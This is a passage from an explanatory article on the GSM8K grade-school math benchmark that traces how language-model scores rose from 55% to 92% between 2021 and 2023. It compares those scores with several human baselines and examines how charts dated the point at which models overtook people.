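# When language models passed the human baseline on GSM8K grade-school math

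## The GSM8K test and its first human score, 2021

GSM8K (short for Grade School Math 8K) is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems in English, which the AI company OpenAI released in October 2021 to measure how well language models handle multi-step reasoning. It is also the basis of a 2023 claim that AI had overtaken people at grade-school mathematics. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92.0% on the test, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The charts in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a Contextual AI blog post by Douwe Kiela and three colleagues, show models passing the human level at about that point. The comparison reached a wider public through Henshall's TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023) and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*.

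The date when language models passed the human baseline depends on which human score one uses. The first score OpenAI published was 60%, from a group of children, and models passed it in 2022. A later score for qualified adults is higher than GPT-4's 92%.

### Models, benchmarks and baselines

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It answers a question by generating one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. Working token by token was awkward for arithmetic because the models of 2021 had no mechanism for going back to correct a mistake, so an early error in a solution usually made every later line wrong.

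A benchmark is a standard test for language models. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), it typically consists of one or more datasets and a metric, which is a rule for turning performance into a number. GSM8K's dataset is its word problems, and its metric is the percentage solved.

A human baseline is a group of people's score on a test, used as the mark that a model must pass on the same test. It depends a good deal on who those people are and the conditions they work under. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They should have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. OpenAI's 2021 exercise was much more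 informal.

### A problem and its scoring

One problem from the set concerns a snack booth at a carnival. The booth takes $50 a day from popcorn and three times as much from cotton candy. Over five days it has to cover $30 in rent and $75 for ingredients. How much does it earn after those costs? The official solution has five steps:

1. Cotton candy brings in 50 × 3 = $150 a day.
2. Both products together bring in 150 + 50 = $200 a day.
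3. Five days bring in 200 × 5 = $1,000.
4. The costs come to 30 + 75 = $105.
5. The booth earns 1,000 − 105 = $895.

The sums are easy, but it is harder to work out which ones to do and in what order, and to see that the rent is one payment for the whole period rather than a daily charge.

Only the final answer counts toward the score. Each official solution ends with four hash signs followed by the answer. The scoring code in OpenAI's *Grade School Math* (2021), the dataset's public repository, extracts the number after the same marker in the model's output and compares it with the official answer. Because the code doesn't check the steps, a model gets full credit for reaching the correct answer of 895 through bad reasoning, but no credit if it gets four steps right and a mistake in the fifth makes its answer wrong.

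### Building the problem set

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the test, explains that OpenAI paid people to write new problems because earlier collections were small, relied heavily on templates, or contained many mistakes. In one of them, MathQA, about 30% of the entries had inconsistencies. OpenAI first hired freelancers through Upwork, who produced about a thousand problems with written solutions. It then hired Surge AI, a data-labeling company, to produce the rest.

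Surge AI has published the instructions that OpenAI gave the writers. A solution had to take between two and eight steps and use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every calculation had to be simple enough to do in one's head, and the answer had to be a whole number. Writers could not reuse a setting. Surge AI favored people with degrees in mathematics, science or engineering, and had a qualified colleague review each newcomer's first five problems before admitting that person to the team.

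Writers could also copy, adapt or ignore seed questions that OpenAI generated with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This gave a language model a possible role in writing a test for language models, but the seeds seem to have had little influence. Surge AI reports that they often made no sense. One seed was a problem about finding John's favorite number, given only that it was the square root of George's least favorite number. Most writers found it easier to start from nothing, according to Surge AI.

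To keep the problems from resembling one another, Surge AI converted each problem's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compared all pairs, and rejected those that were too similar. In one rejected pair, both problems had the same structure, but one was about bottles of soda and water and the other about pens and pencils. A model that has studied the soda problem can solve the pen problem by swapping the numbers, so a test full of such pairs would measure little beyond that skill.

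To check the answers, workers then solved every problem again, each taking only problems they had not written. If the new answer differed from the original, the team fixed or discarded the problem. According to Surge AI's account, two new people solved each problem. Some disagreements came from wording rather than arithmetic. In one example, a boy named Nathan adds "an extra blanket" to his bed when he is cold, each blanket warms him by 3 degrees, and one night he adds seven. If the question is how much his blankets warm him, the answer is 21 degrees, or 24 if one blanket was already on the bed.

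After these repairs, Cobbe and colleagues ran a second round of checks on a smaller subset, and contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. They used this figure to estimate how many problems contain serious errors or ambiguities, and noted that subtler errors may be more common. One of the three sample problems in the paper has a serious error. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda, or 36 cans, for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 cans and leaves 14. The official solution adds an extra 3 to the sum, gets 25, and gives the answer as 11, so the scoring rule would count a correct answer of 14 as wrong.

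OpenAI divided the dataset into training problems, which a model may learn from, and test problems, which researchers should use only to measure it. The paper gives round figures of 7,500 and 1,000, but the released files contain slightly more problems in total. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, or 8,792 in all. If the 1.7% estimate holds for the test portion, about 22 of its problems are faulty, and a flawless solver would score about 98%.

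### What the models of 2021 could do

Cobbe and colleagues first tried fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on the training problems and had each model produce one solution per test problem. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, solved about 33%. A version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% when trained to write out its intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer.

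Scores rose slowly with model size, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. Extending that line, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, some 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. The two scores above give a similar figure. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 29, added about 12 points. At that rate, another 47 points would take nearly four more increases of the same factor, or a model of between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> parameters. Cobbe and colleagues called their extrapolation naive. It assumed that the line would stay straight over five orders of magnitude, and it covered only one method and one training set. They also thought that reaching 80% with the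 175-billion-parameter model would probably take at least a hundred times more training problems.

To get around this, they trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a proposed solution is correct. They first fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, but for only two passes, because longer training made its solutions too similar. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each training problem, roughly 750,000 in total. They labeled each one right or wrong by its final number and trained the verifier on those labels. For a test problem, the generator produced 100 candidate solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

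The approach works because recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one, and because a generator that usually fails may still succeed a few times in a hundred. The verifier's training labels depended only on the final number, so some solutions with bad reasoning but the right answer were labeled correct. With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" attributes to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Still, with the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, about the same gain as from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

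All of these models also had a calculator. The GPT-3 models often got plain arithmetic wrong, even though the writers' guidelines had asked for sums that a person can do mentally. The researchers therefore marked each calculation in the training solutions with an annotation. Whenever a model produced one of these annotations during the test, a short program calculated the result and inserted it in place of the model's own answer.

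The full system, with 175-billion-parameter models, reached about 55%. Google Research's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* later cited that figure as the best result on GSM8K before its own.

### The children's 60%

The first human score appeared in OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, not in the paper. A "small sample of 9-12 year olds" scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset, and OpenAI's system scored 55% on the same problems. OpenAI wrote that the system solved about 90% as many problems as real kids. It thanked the students who volunteered to take the test in the post's acknowledgments but published nothing else about them.

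OpenAI gave the children's age range, and its acknowledgments show that they were volunteers. It did not say how many children took part, how many problems they attempted, how it chose the problems, how long the children had, or whether they could use a calculator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard, covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge but is still a useful guide to what is missing. It asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

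The gap between 55% and 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the number of problems. On a 20-problem test, five points is one problem. If the problems are treated as a random sample of the dataset, the standard error of a 55% score (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 11 points for 20 problems and 5 points for 100. The children's average is also uncertain, by an amount that depends mostly on how many children there were. The system and the children got the same problems, which removes one source of noise because neither could have had the easier test. But the result is compatible with the two being level or with the children being well ahead.

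The conditions also differed. The system had trained on more than 7,000 problems of the same kind, had a calculator, and picked its answer from 100 attempts. There is no record of whether the children had seen a sample problem beforehand. The 60% still describes how those children did that day, but it is weak evidence about 9-to-12-year-olds in general and no evidence about adults.

The paper contains no human score. Its only comment on human performance is that "a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem," which described the test's design and was not a measured result. It does not contradict the 60% figure, since American middle school pupils are about 11 to 14 and most of the age range in OpenAI's sample is younger. The closest thing to an adult result in the paper is the second round of answer checks, in which contractors agreed on 98.3% of the problems. This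 does not work as a baseline, because the first round had already repaired or removed the problems on which people disagreed.

Someone who can solve every problem may still get some wrong in a sitting. Surge AI, which had watched technically trained adults work through thousands of them, remarked that even people with mathematics PhDs from MIT inevitably make mistakes on middle-school problems. In 2021, OpenAI did not try to measure how many mistakes an ordinary careful adult would make on GSM8K.

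## How model scores rose from 55% to 92%, 2022 to 2023

The best published score on GSM8K rose from 55% in October 2021 to 92.0% in March 2023. Language models grew larger, and researchers also found better ways to use trained models. They changed the examples in the model's input, and then had it solve each problem dozens of times and took the most common answer. Because the methods differ so much, GSM8K scores are often not directly comparable.

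### Chain-of-thought prompting

Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of GSM8K problems. Few-shot prompting needs no such training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user gives the model a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text in the same pattern.

The form of the examples in a prompt matters a great deal. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt begins with a solved example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In standard prompting, the example gives only Roger's total, 11, and the model likewise answers the apple problem immediately, with an incorrect 27. In chain-of-thought prompting,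 the example includes the working: two cans of three make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the correct answer.

Once the model has written the 3, it can use that number in the next step. Without the written steps, it has to produce the final number directly from the question.

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on GSM8K using eight worked examples. PaLM, a Google model, had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It solved 17.9% of the problems with standard prompting and 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. The score rose to 58.6% when a program redid the arithmetic in PaLM's written steps. PaLM produced one solution per problem in all three cases.

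"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested several explanations for the improvement, using LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that scored 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. LaMDA scored 5.4% when prompted to write only an equation before the answer. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps, which tested whether the extra computation from a longer output was enough to help. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. The gain therefore seems to depend on writing the steps in words before the answer. LaMDA's chain-of-thought score also ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%, depending on who wrote the steps in the examples and how tersely.

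Because GSM8K's scoring ignores the reasoning steps, Wei and colleagues checked LaMDA's by hand. Of 50 correct solutions, all but one or two used sound reasoning, so lucky answers don't seem to have contributed much to the model's score. Of 50 incorrect solutions, 46% were nearly right, with errors such as an arithmetic slip or a single missing step.

### PaLM's 58% and the "60% average"

Google announced PaLM on April 4, 2022. The announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), reported a GSM8K score of 58%, compared with the previous best of 55% from OpenAI's verifier system. PaLM probably used a calculator to reach 58%, since its scores without one are closer to 57%.

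Narang and Chowdhery of Google found the result especially interesting because it approached "the 60% average of problems solved by 9-12 year olds". OpenAI had described the 60% as the score of a small sample of children. Narang and Chowdhery did not mention the sample and presented the figure as an average for the age group, although they reported no new test of children. They also called 9-to-12-year-olds the target audience for the problems, whereas OpenAI had designed the test with a bright middle school student in mind.

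PaLM's score of 58% was now two points below the children's 60%. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of PaLM's score is about 1.4 points, so the gap was small even if we treat the 60% as exact.

### Voting, and the first score above 60%

PaLM passed 60% two days later without any further training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had it solve each problem 40 times and vote on the answer. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

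1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt, with the same worked examples as before.
2. Sample many solutions. Normally the model takes the most probable token at each point, which gives the same solution every time. Here it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the solutions differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, ignore the steps, and return the answer that occurs most often.

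Suppose a model solves the snack booth problem five times. Two solutions reach the correct answer of $895. A third charges the $30 rent every day instead of once and gets $775. The fourth leaves out the popcorn and gets $645, and the fifth subtracts wrongly at the end and gets $905. The vote returns $895, although three of the five solutions are wrong. This works as long as the mistakes lead to different answers. If three solutions had charged the rent daily, the vote would have returned $775.

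PaLM scored 56.5% in this study with one solution per problem. Voting over 40 solutions raised the score to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs with little variation. The method uses eight worked examples and about 40 times the computation of a single solution, but unlike OpenAI's 2021 system, it needs no verifier or training problems.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the solutions that PaLM rated as more probable. This gave 74.1%, no better than a simple count, because PaLM's solutions all had nearly the same probability after adjustment for length. The probabilities were therefore a poor guide to which solutions were right, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why earlier researchers had needed to train a separate model to judge solutions.

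The first published score above the children's 60% appears to be PaLM's 74.4%, reported in the paper's second version, dated April 6, 2022. The first version, from March, contained no GSM8K score above 60%, and Google still presented 58% as the best result on April 4. A third version, later that year, added code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's Codex series for writing computer code, which scored 60.1% with one solution and 78.0% with voting.

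### Minerva, and how Google saw the 60% mark

The next gain came from additional training on mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Standard text cleaning often removes formulas, so they processed the web pages to keep them. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 58.8% on GSM8K with one solution per problem and 78.5% when the most common answer among 40 solutions was used. It had no calculator, and the researchers did not train it specifically on GSM8K.

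Minerva scored 78.5%, more than 18 points above the children's score, but Google did not present this as overtaking people. In the June 30, 2022 announcement, *Minerva*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote that language models "still fall far short of human-level performance" in quantitative reasoning. They compared Minerva's score with the previous best model score of 74.4% and gave no human score. They described GSM8K's problems as ones that a talented middle school student should be able to solve, which implies a standard near 100%.

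Their remark about human-level performance covered quantitative reasoning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about GSM8K. It included harder tests on which Minerva did much worse, scoring 50.3% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, and 30.8% on problems from university courses. Still, Google's researchers had mentioned the 60% in April, when PaLM was approaching it, but not in June, when Minerva was well past it. They do not seem to have regarded it as the human level in any general sense.

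Both of the 2022 scores that clearly passed 60% by this point relied on voting. A stricter comparison allows only one solution per problem, just as a child taking a test hands in one answer. By that standard, Minerva was still just below 60% in June. In the October 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues reported 63.1% for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, one solution per problem and no calculator. Allowing only one solution therefore delays the date when models passed 60% by some months, but it still falls in 2022.

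### GPT-4's 92%

GPT-4 scored 92.0% when its prompt included five solved examples with chains of thought. OpenAI lists no voting, verifier or calculator for this result, so GPT-4 appears to have generated only one solution per problem.

The company tested the base model, which is GPT-4 after its main training on text but before further training with human feedback for public use. The choice of version may not have affected the score much, since the base model averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams and the further-trained model averaged 74.0%. The differences were larger on individual mathematics exams. The base model did better on the math section of the SAT (91.4% against 86.2%) and worse on the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants (57.5% against 67.5%).

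OpenAI put three other scores beside the 92.0%:

- GPT-3.5, its previous model, had 57.1%.
- Minerva, as the best outside model with few-shot prompting, had 58.8%.
- A system based on Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind, had 87.3%. Its developers had trained it for this benchmark and used a second model to choose among its solutions, much as OpenAI had done in 2021.

The size of GPT-4's lead depends on which of these scores it is compared with. Minerva's single-solution score of 58.8% is the fairer comparison, but it makes the jump look larger than the rise in the best published result. Minerva had already reached 78.5% with voting, and the Chinchilla system was less than five points behind GPT-4.

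GPT-3.5's prompt probably included worked steps, as GPT-4's did, although OpenAI describes GPT-4's prompt as "5-shot chain-of-thought" and GPT-3.5's only as "5-shot". If it didn't, some of the 35-point difference between the models would come from the prompt. Wei and colleagues had tested two OpenAI models from 2022, which scored only 15.6% and 19.7% with standard prompting but 46.9% and 63.1% with chains of thought. GPT-3.5's 57.1% fits the second range much better.

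### GSM8K problems in GPT-4's training data

GPT-4's main training data also included parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets, which OpenAI added to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the data. OpenAI held back some problems from the training sets, so any particular one may or may not have been included.

Using the training problems is different from training on the test. The training problems, which the fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 2021 also used, can teach a model what such problems look like, how long the solutions are, and how to handle phrases such as "three times as much", but they do not contain the answers to the 1,319 test problems. A model trained on the test problems could get full marks by reproducing memorized answers, so its score would be little evidence of whether it could solve a new problem. Surge AI also screened for near-duplicates,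 so a model should rarely be able to solve a test problem by reusing a memorized training solution with different numbers.

GPT-4's score is harder to compare with PaLM's or Minerva's because GPT-4 was trained on problems from the GSM8K training set, while the other two models had only eight worked examples. OpenAI recommended reading the 92.0% as between a true few-shot result and the result of training for the benchmark.

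OpenAI also checked whether the training data contained test problems. It removed spaces and symbols from the text, took three random 50-character strings from each problem it checked, and searched the training data for them. About 1% of the GSM8K problems had a match. Counting all of those as wrong would lower GPT-4's score by only about a point, to 91%. But the search could miss reworded copies, and later researchers wrote new problems to look for that kind of leak, as in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

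### Where the gains came from

The main scores rest on quite different conditions:

| System | Date | Score | Solutions per problem | Training on GSM8K | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with verifier | October 2021 | 55% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| PaLM | April 4, 2022 | 58% | 1 | None reported | Probably |
| PaLM with voting | April 6, 2022 | 74.4% | 40 | None reported | No |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 58.8% | 1 | None reported | No |
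| Minerva with voting | June 2022 | 78.5% | 40 | None reported | No |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | October 2022 | 63.1% | 1 | None reported | No |
| Chinchilla system | Before March 2023 | 87.3% | Several | Yes | Not stated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92.0% | 1 | Part of the training set | None listed |

The effects of prompting, voting and extra mathematical training are easiest to separate in PaLM and Minerva, because the largest versions of both have 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 17.9% with standard prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting added about 39 points, voting added another 18, and Minerva's extra mathematical training added 4, for a total of 78.5%. The last two gains depend somewhat on the order in which they are counted. If the mathematical training is counted before voting, it adds only 2.3 points, and voting then adds almost 20.

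The mathematical training helped the smaller models much more. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that it raised the 62-billion-parameter version from 33.0% to 52.4% and the 8-billion-parameter version from 4.1% to 16.2%, again with one solution per problem. The largest model may have gained less because it received only 26 billion tokens of this training, compared with 109 billion for the middle version and 164 billion for the smallest.

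The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM at three sizes:

| PaLM parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest model scored 13 points higher than the smallest with standard prompting and almost 53 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't improve the smallest model's score, which suggests that writing out steps helps only fairly capable models. For example, one problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

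Small score differences between papers mean little. With chain-of-thought prompting and one solution per problem, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% in one paper and 33.0% in another, and code-davinci-002 scored 60.1% and 63.1%. These differences of about three points are larger than the gap between PaLM's 58% and the children's 60%.

The 2021 forecast that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to score 80% covered only fine-tuning. Minerva came within two points of that score with less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters.

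GPT-4 scored about 33 points more than Minerva did with a single solution, but this gain can't be broken down in the same way because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power used to train it, its training method or most details of its data. OpenAI also gave no score for a version trained without the GSM8K problems, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from training on them.

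## Which human score the charts used, and how the date changes with it

Kiela and his colleagues drew their 2023 chart to show how quickly models outgrow tests. It updates a 2021 figure published with Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that change as models improve. In its post, Contextual AI called the old figure "hopelessly outdated" and added newer tests of language models. Each test has its own line, which shows the best model scores over time on a scale where the human score is zero.

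TIME published a version in Henshall's article on August 2, 2023, and labeled the GSM8K line "Grade school math". The article's text covers computing power, data and algorithms, but not GSM8K. Our World in Data published its version in April 2024 and labeled the line "Math problem-solving", omitting the grade level.

The charts use different scales, but this doesn't affect when a line crosses the human level. Contextual AI puts the starting point at −1 and the human score at 0. Our World in Data multiplies these values by 100, so its lines start at −100. TIME's scale runs from 0% at the starting point to 100% at the human score.

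### The formula

Contextual AI calculates each point on a line as follows:

relative score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

X is the model's score, Human is the human baseline, and Start is the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The vertical bars keep the denominator positive. The formula measures a model's distance from the human score in units of the original gap between model and human.

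For GSM8K, Start is presumably the 55% scored by OpenAI's verifier system. The table shows the results for two later scores under each of three human baselines.

| Human score | Minerva with voting, 78.5% (2022) | GPT-4, 92% (2023) | GPT-4 on Our World in Data's scale | GPT-4 on TIME's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +3.7 | +6.4 | +640 | 740% |
| 96.8% | −0.44 | −0.11 | −11 | 89% |
| 100% | −0.48 | −0.18 | −18 | 82% |

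With the children's 60%, both models are far above the human level. With either of the higher baselines, both fall short.

GPT-4's relative score of +6.4 is so large because the children scored only five percentage points above the starting point. The formula divides GPT-4's 32-point lead by 5, so each percentage point counts for 0.2 on the scale. With a human score of 100%, the formula divides by 45, and each point counts for about 0.02. If the children had scored 57%, the same GPT-4 result would have given a relative score of +17.5. If they had scored 55%, the formula would have divided by zero.

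The starting point does not affect the date. It changes how high or low a line runs, but whether a score is above or below zero depends only on X and Human.

### The missing human score

Neither Contextual AI's post nor Our World in Data's notes give the human score used for GSM8K. Contextual AI must have used one, because the formula can't produce a line without it.

The usual reading of the charts is that the line first rises above zero with GPT-4. In that case the human score lies between the best earlier score on the line and 92%. The lower limit depends on which earlier results the chart includes:

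- It is 58.8% if the chart includes only few-shot results with one solution per problem, the best of which OpenAI took to be Minerva's.
- It is 78.5% if the chart also includes voting.
- It is 87.3% if the chart includes the Chinchilla system, which had trained for the benchmark.

The children's 60% fits only the first case. None of the published human results falls between 78.5% and 92%.

There is also evidence against the usual reading in a table posted with another version of the chart. Belan's *AI vs. Humans* (2023) presented that version for Visual Capitalist on August 25, using Contextual AI's data. The table, which appears with the same graphic in *AI vs. Humans* on the chart-sharing site Voronoi, lists the year in which AI matched human performance on each test. It gives a year for six of the eight skills, from 2015 for image recognition to 2023 for common-sense completion, but the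 entry for grade school math is "N/A".

The "N/A" probably means "not yet". The only other skill marked "N/A" is code generation, where GPT-4 solved just 67% of the problems in the HumanEval test, according to the research group AI Impacts. Belan's text also says that AI has surpassed people in quite a few areas and "looks set to overtake humans elsewhere". In the table, "elsewhere" could only mean the two skills without a year.

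If that is right, the human score behind the chart was above 92%, and the chart does not show models overtaking people on GSM8K in 2023. The human score may have been 100%, which Cobbe and colleagues expected of a bright middle school student. GPT-4 would then be at −0.18 on a line that began at −1, close enough to zero that a reader could mistake it for a crossing on a small chart.

A human score above 92% explains more of the evidence than 60% does. If the human score were 60%, the line would have ended more than six times as far above the human level as it started below it, and Visual Capitalist would have had no reason to leave out the year. However, the table is one outlet's reading of the data, and an "N/A" can have other causes.

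### Three adults and the 96.8% baseline

The best-documented human score on GSM8K came after the chart, so the chart can't have used it. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a score of 96.8% in an analysis that placed AI models on a scale of human expertise. It classed the people who got this score as "skilled generalists", one of the scale's four levels, and described them as qualified annotators with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed an exam.

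The Lab's table gives GSM8K itself as the source of the human score, but the 2021 paper contains no such score. The table's description matches the 96.77% reported in *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024). *GSM-Plus* rewrote each of the 1,319 test problems in eight ways to test whether models could still solve them, and included a human score for comparison.

Three people hired through a crowdsourcing platform run by the Chinese technology company Tencent worked on 450 questions, of which 50 were original GSM8K problems and 400 were rewritten versions. Each person had completed more than 1,000 tasks on the platform and passed a nine-question qualifying exam.

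Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on all 1,319 original problems. It scored 93.25%, slightly higher than in OpenAI's own test and 3.5 points below the three adults.

That gap is too small to show that the adults were better. A score of 96.8% on 50 problems means one or two mistakes. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The same people scored 98.75% on the rewritten problems, which Li and colleagues regarded as no easier for humans, so the two-point difference between their scores is probably chance.

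The 96.77% figure is also odd, because no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives it, and neither does any out of 150, the total if all three people had answered every problem. They may have answered different numbers of problems, in which case the sample could be smaller than it seems.

The test takers were also unusually well qualified. Their score is a reasonable estimate for careful, educated adults who are used to this kind of work, but it is probably too high for adults in general. No one seems to have given GSM8K to the kind of representative sample that Google DeepMind's framework recommends.

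### A human test of speed

The data company Scale AI ran a larger human trial, but it measured how many problems people could solve in 15 minutes. The company had written a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K and needed to check that the two sets were equally hard. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that 14 annotators who had not helped write the new problems solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in that time. Scale AI rewarded them according to the number they solved.

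They solved 4.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93, and 4.36 when they repeated the exercise with the new set. This was enough for Scale AI's purpose, since it showed that people found the two sets about equally hard.

The annotators' average of 4.07 problems solved in 15 minutes can't serve as a baseline for the models' scores. An annotator who solved four problems may have attempted four or seven, so the average can't be converted to a percentage. A model that answers in seconds would easily beat that average even if half its answers were wrong.

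The trial helps explain why human scores on GSM8K come from such small samples. The annotators needed about 3.7 minutes for each problem they solved. At that rate, one person would take about 81 hours to finish the test.

### How far the human scores can be trusted

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that human scores come from studies that differ widely in sample size, incentives, time limits and access to tools. It cites Wei et al. (2025, a different group from the chain-of-thought researchers), who concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI, and who proposed a checklist for better ones.

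The children's 60% does badly by any such standard, because OpenAI published so little about the test. The adult score is better documented. Li and colleagues gave the number of people, their qualifications and where they found them, which are details *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for. It also asks evaluators to justify using a different statistic for humans than for the model. Both percentages meet this requirement, but Scale AI's count of problems solved would need a justification if anyone used it as a baseline.

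Sampling error is also a problem, and it is much larger for the children's score than for the models' scores. GPT-4's 92.0% on 1,319 problems has a margin of about 1.5 points either way. The children's margin is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI tested 20 children and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average would be 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, and the margin about 9 points either way. The average for similar children could then be anywhere from 51% to 69%.

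GPT-4's score and the voting scores of 74.4% and 78.5% are far above that range, but Codex's 63.1% with one solution per problem is inside it. The claim that models outscored children like these in 2022 is therefore fairly safe if voting is allowed, and uncertain if it isn't.

The relative score is much less stable. If the children's average were 69%, GPT-4's relative score would be +1.6. If the average were 51%, it would be about +10, and OpenAI's 2021 system would have been above the human level from the start. With the adult baseline, GPT-4's score stays between roughly zero and −0.18 across the margin of error.

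### The date under each baseline

The table keeps scores from a single solution apart from those that used voting.

| Human baseline | Who was tested | Conditions | First single-solution score above it | First score above it with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Children aged 9 to 12, number unknown | Test drawn from GSM8K, time and tools unknown | Codex, 63.1%, October 2022 | PaLM, 74.4%, April 2022 |
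| 96.8% | Three adults with at least a bachelor's degree | 50 GSM8K problems, after a qualifying exam | No firm date, probably 2024 or 2025 | No firm date |
| 4.07 problems solved | 14 annotators | 15 minutes, rewarded per problem solved | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| 100% | Nobody (an assumed ceiling) | None | Impossible | Impossible |

Human baselines sometimes use voting too. For HellaSwag, the common-sense completion test in the charts, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a human score of 95.6%, based on the majority vote of five crowd workers. A model's voting score would be easier to compare with that kind of baseline.

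The date when models passed the adult baseline is hard to determine because they approached it gradually. LMMarketCap, a site that collects model scores, ranks Llama 3.1 405B first among 15 models. Meta released that model in July 2024, and it scored 96.8%, the same score as the three adults. LLM Stats, a similar site with 47 models, ranks Kimi K2 Instruct first at 97.3%. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released that model in July 2025.

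Neither list is complete, and such sites often combine results from different prompts and methods, so another model may have passed 96.8% earlier. Which model was first hardly matters, because Kimi K2's lead over the adults is half a point and the adults' score is uncertain by about five points. LMMarketCap lists the human baseline for GSM8K as "not established".

A baseline of 100% has no crossing date, because a model can match a perfect score but not exceed it. To match it, a model would have to reproduce the wrong answers in the official solutions.

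## What later tests found about the scores, 2024 to 2026

GSM8K scores are a fair way to compare models with people only if they reflect a general ability to solve grade-school math problems. By 2024 there were good reasons to doubt that they did. The test had been public for more than two years, so its problems and answers could have ended up in training data. A model might solve a familiar problem but fail when someone changed the names or numbers. Some of the official answers were also wrong.

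### New problems that no model had seen

OpenAI's search of GPT-4's training data could have missed reworded test problems. Scale AI avoided this difficulty in 2024 by comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, its newly written set of similar problems. A model that has memorized GSM8K answers, rather than learned to solve such problems, should do worse on GSM1k.

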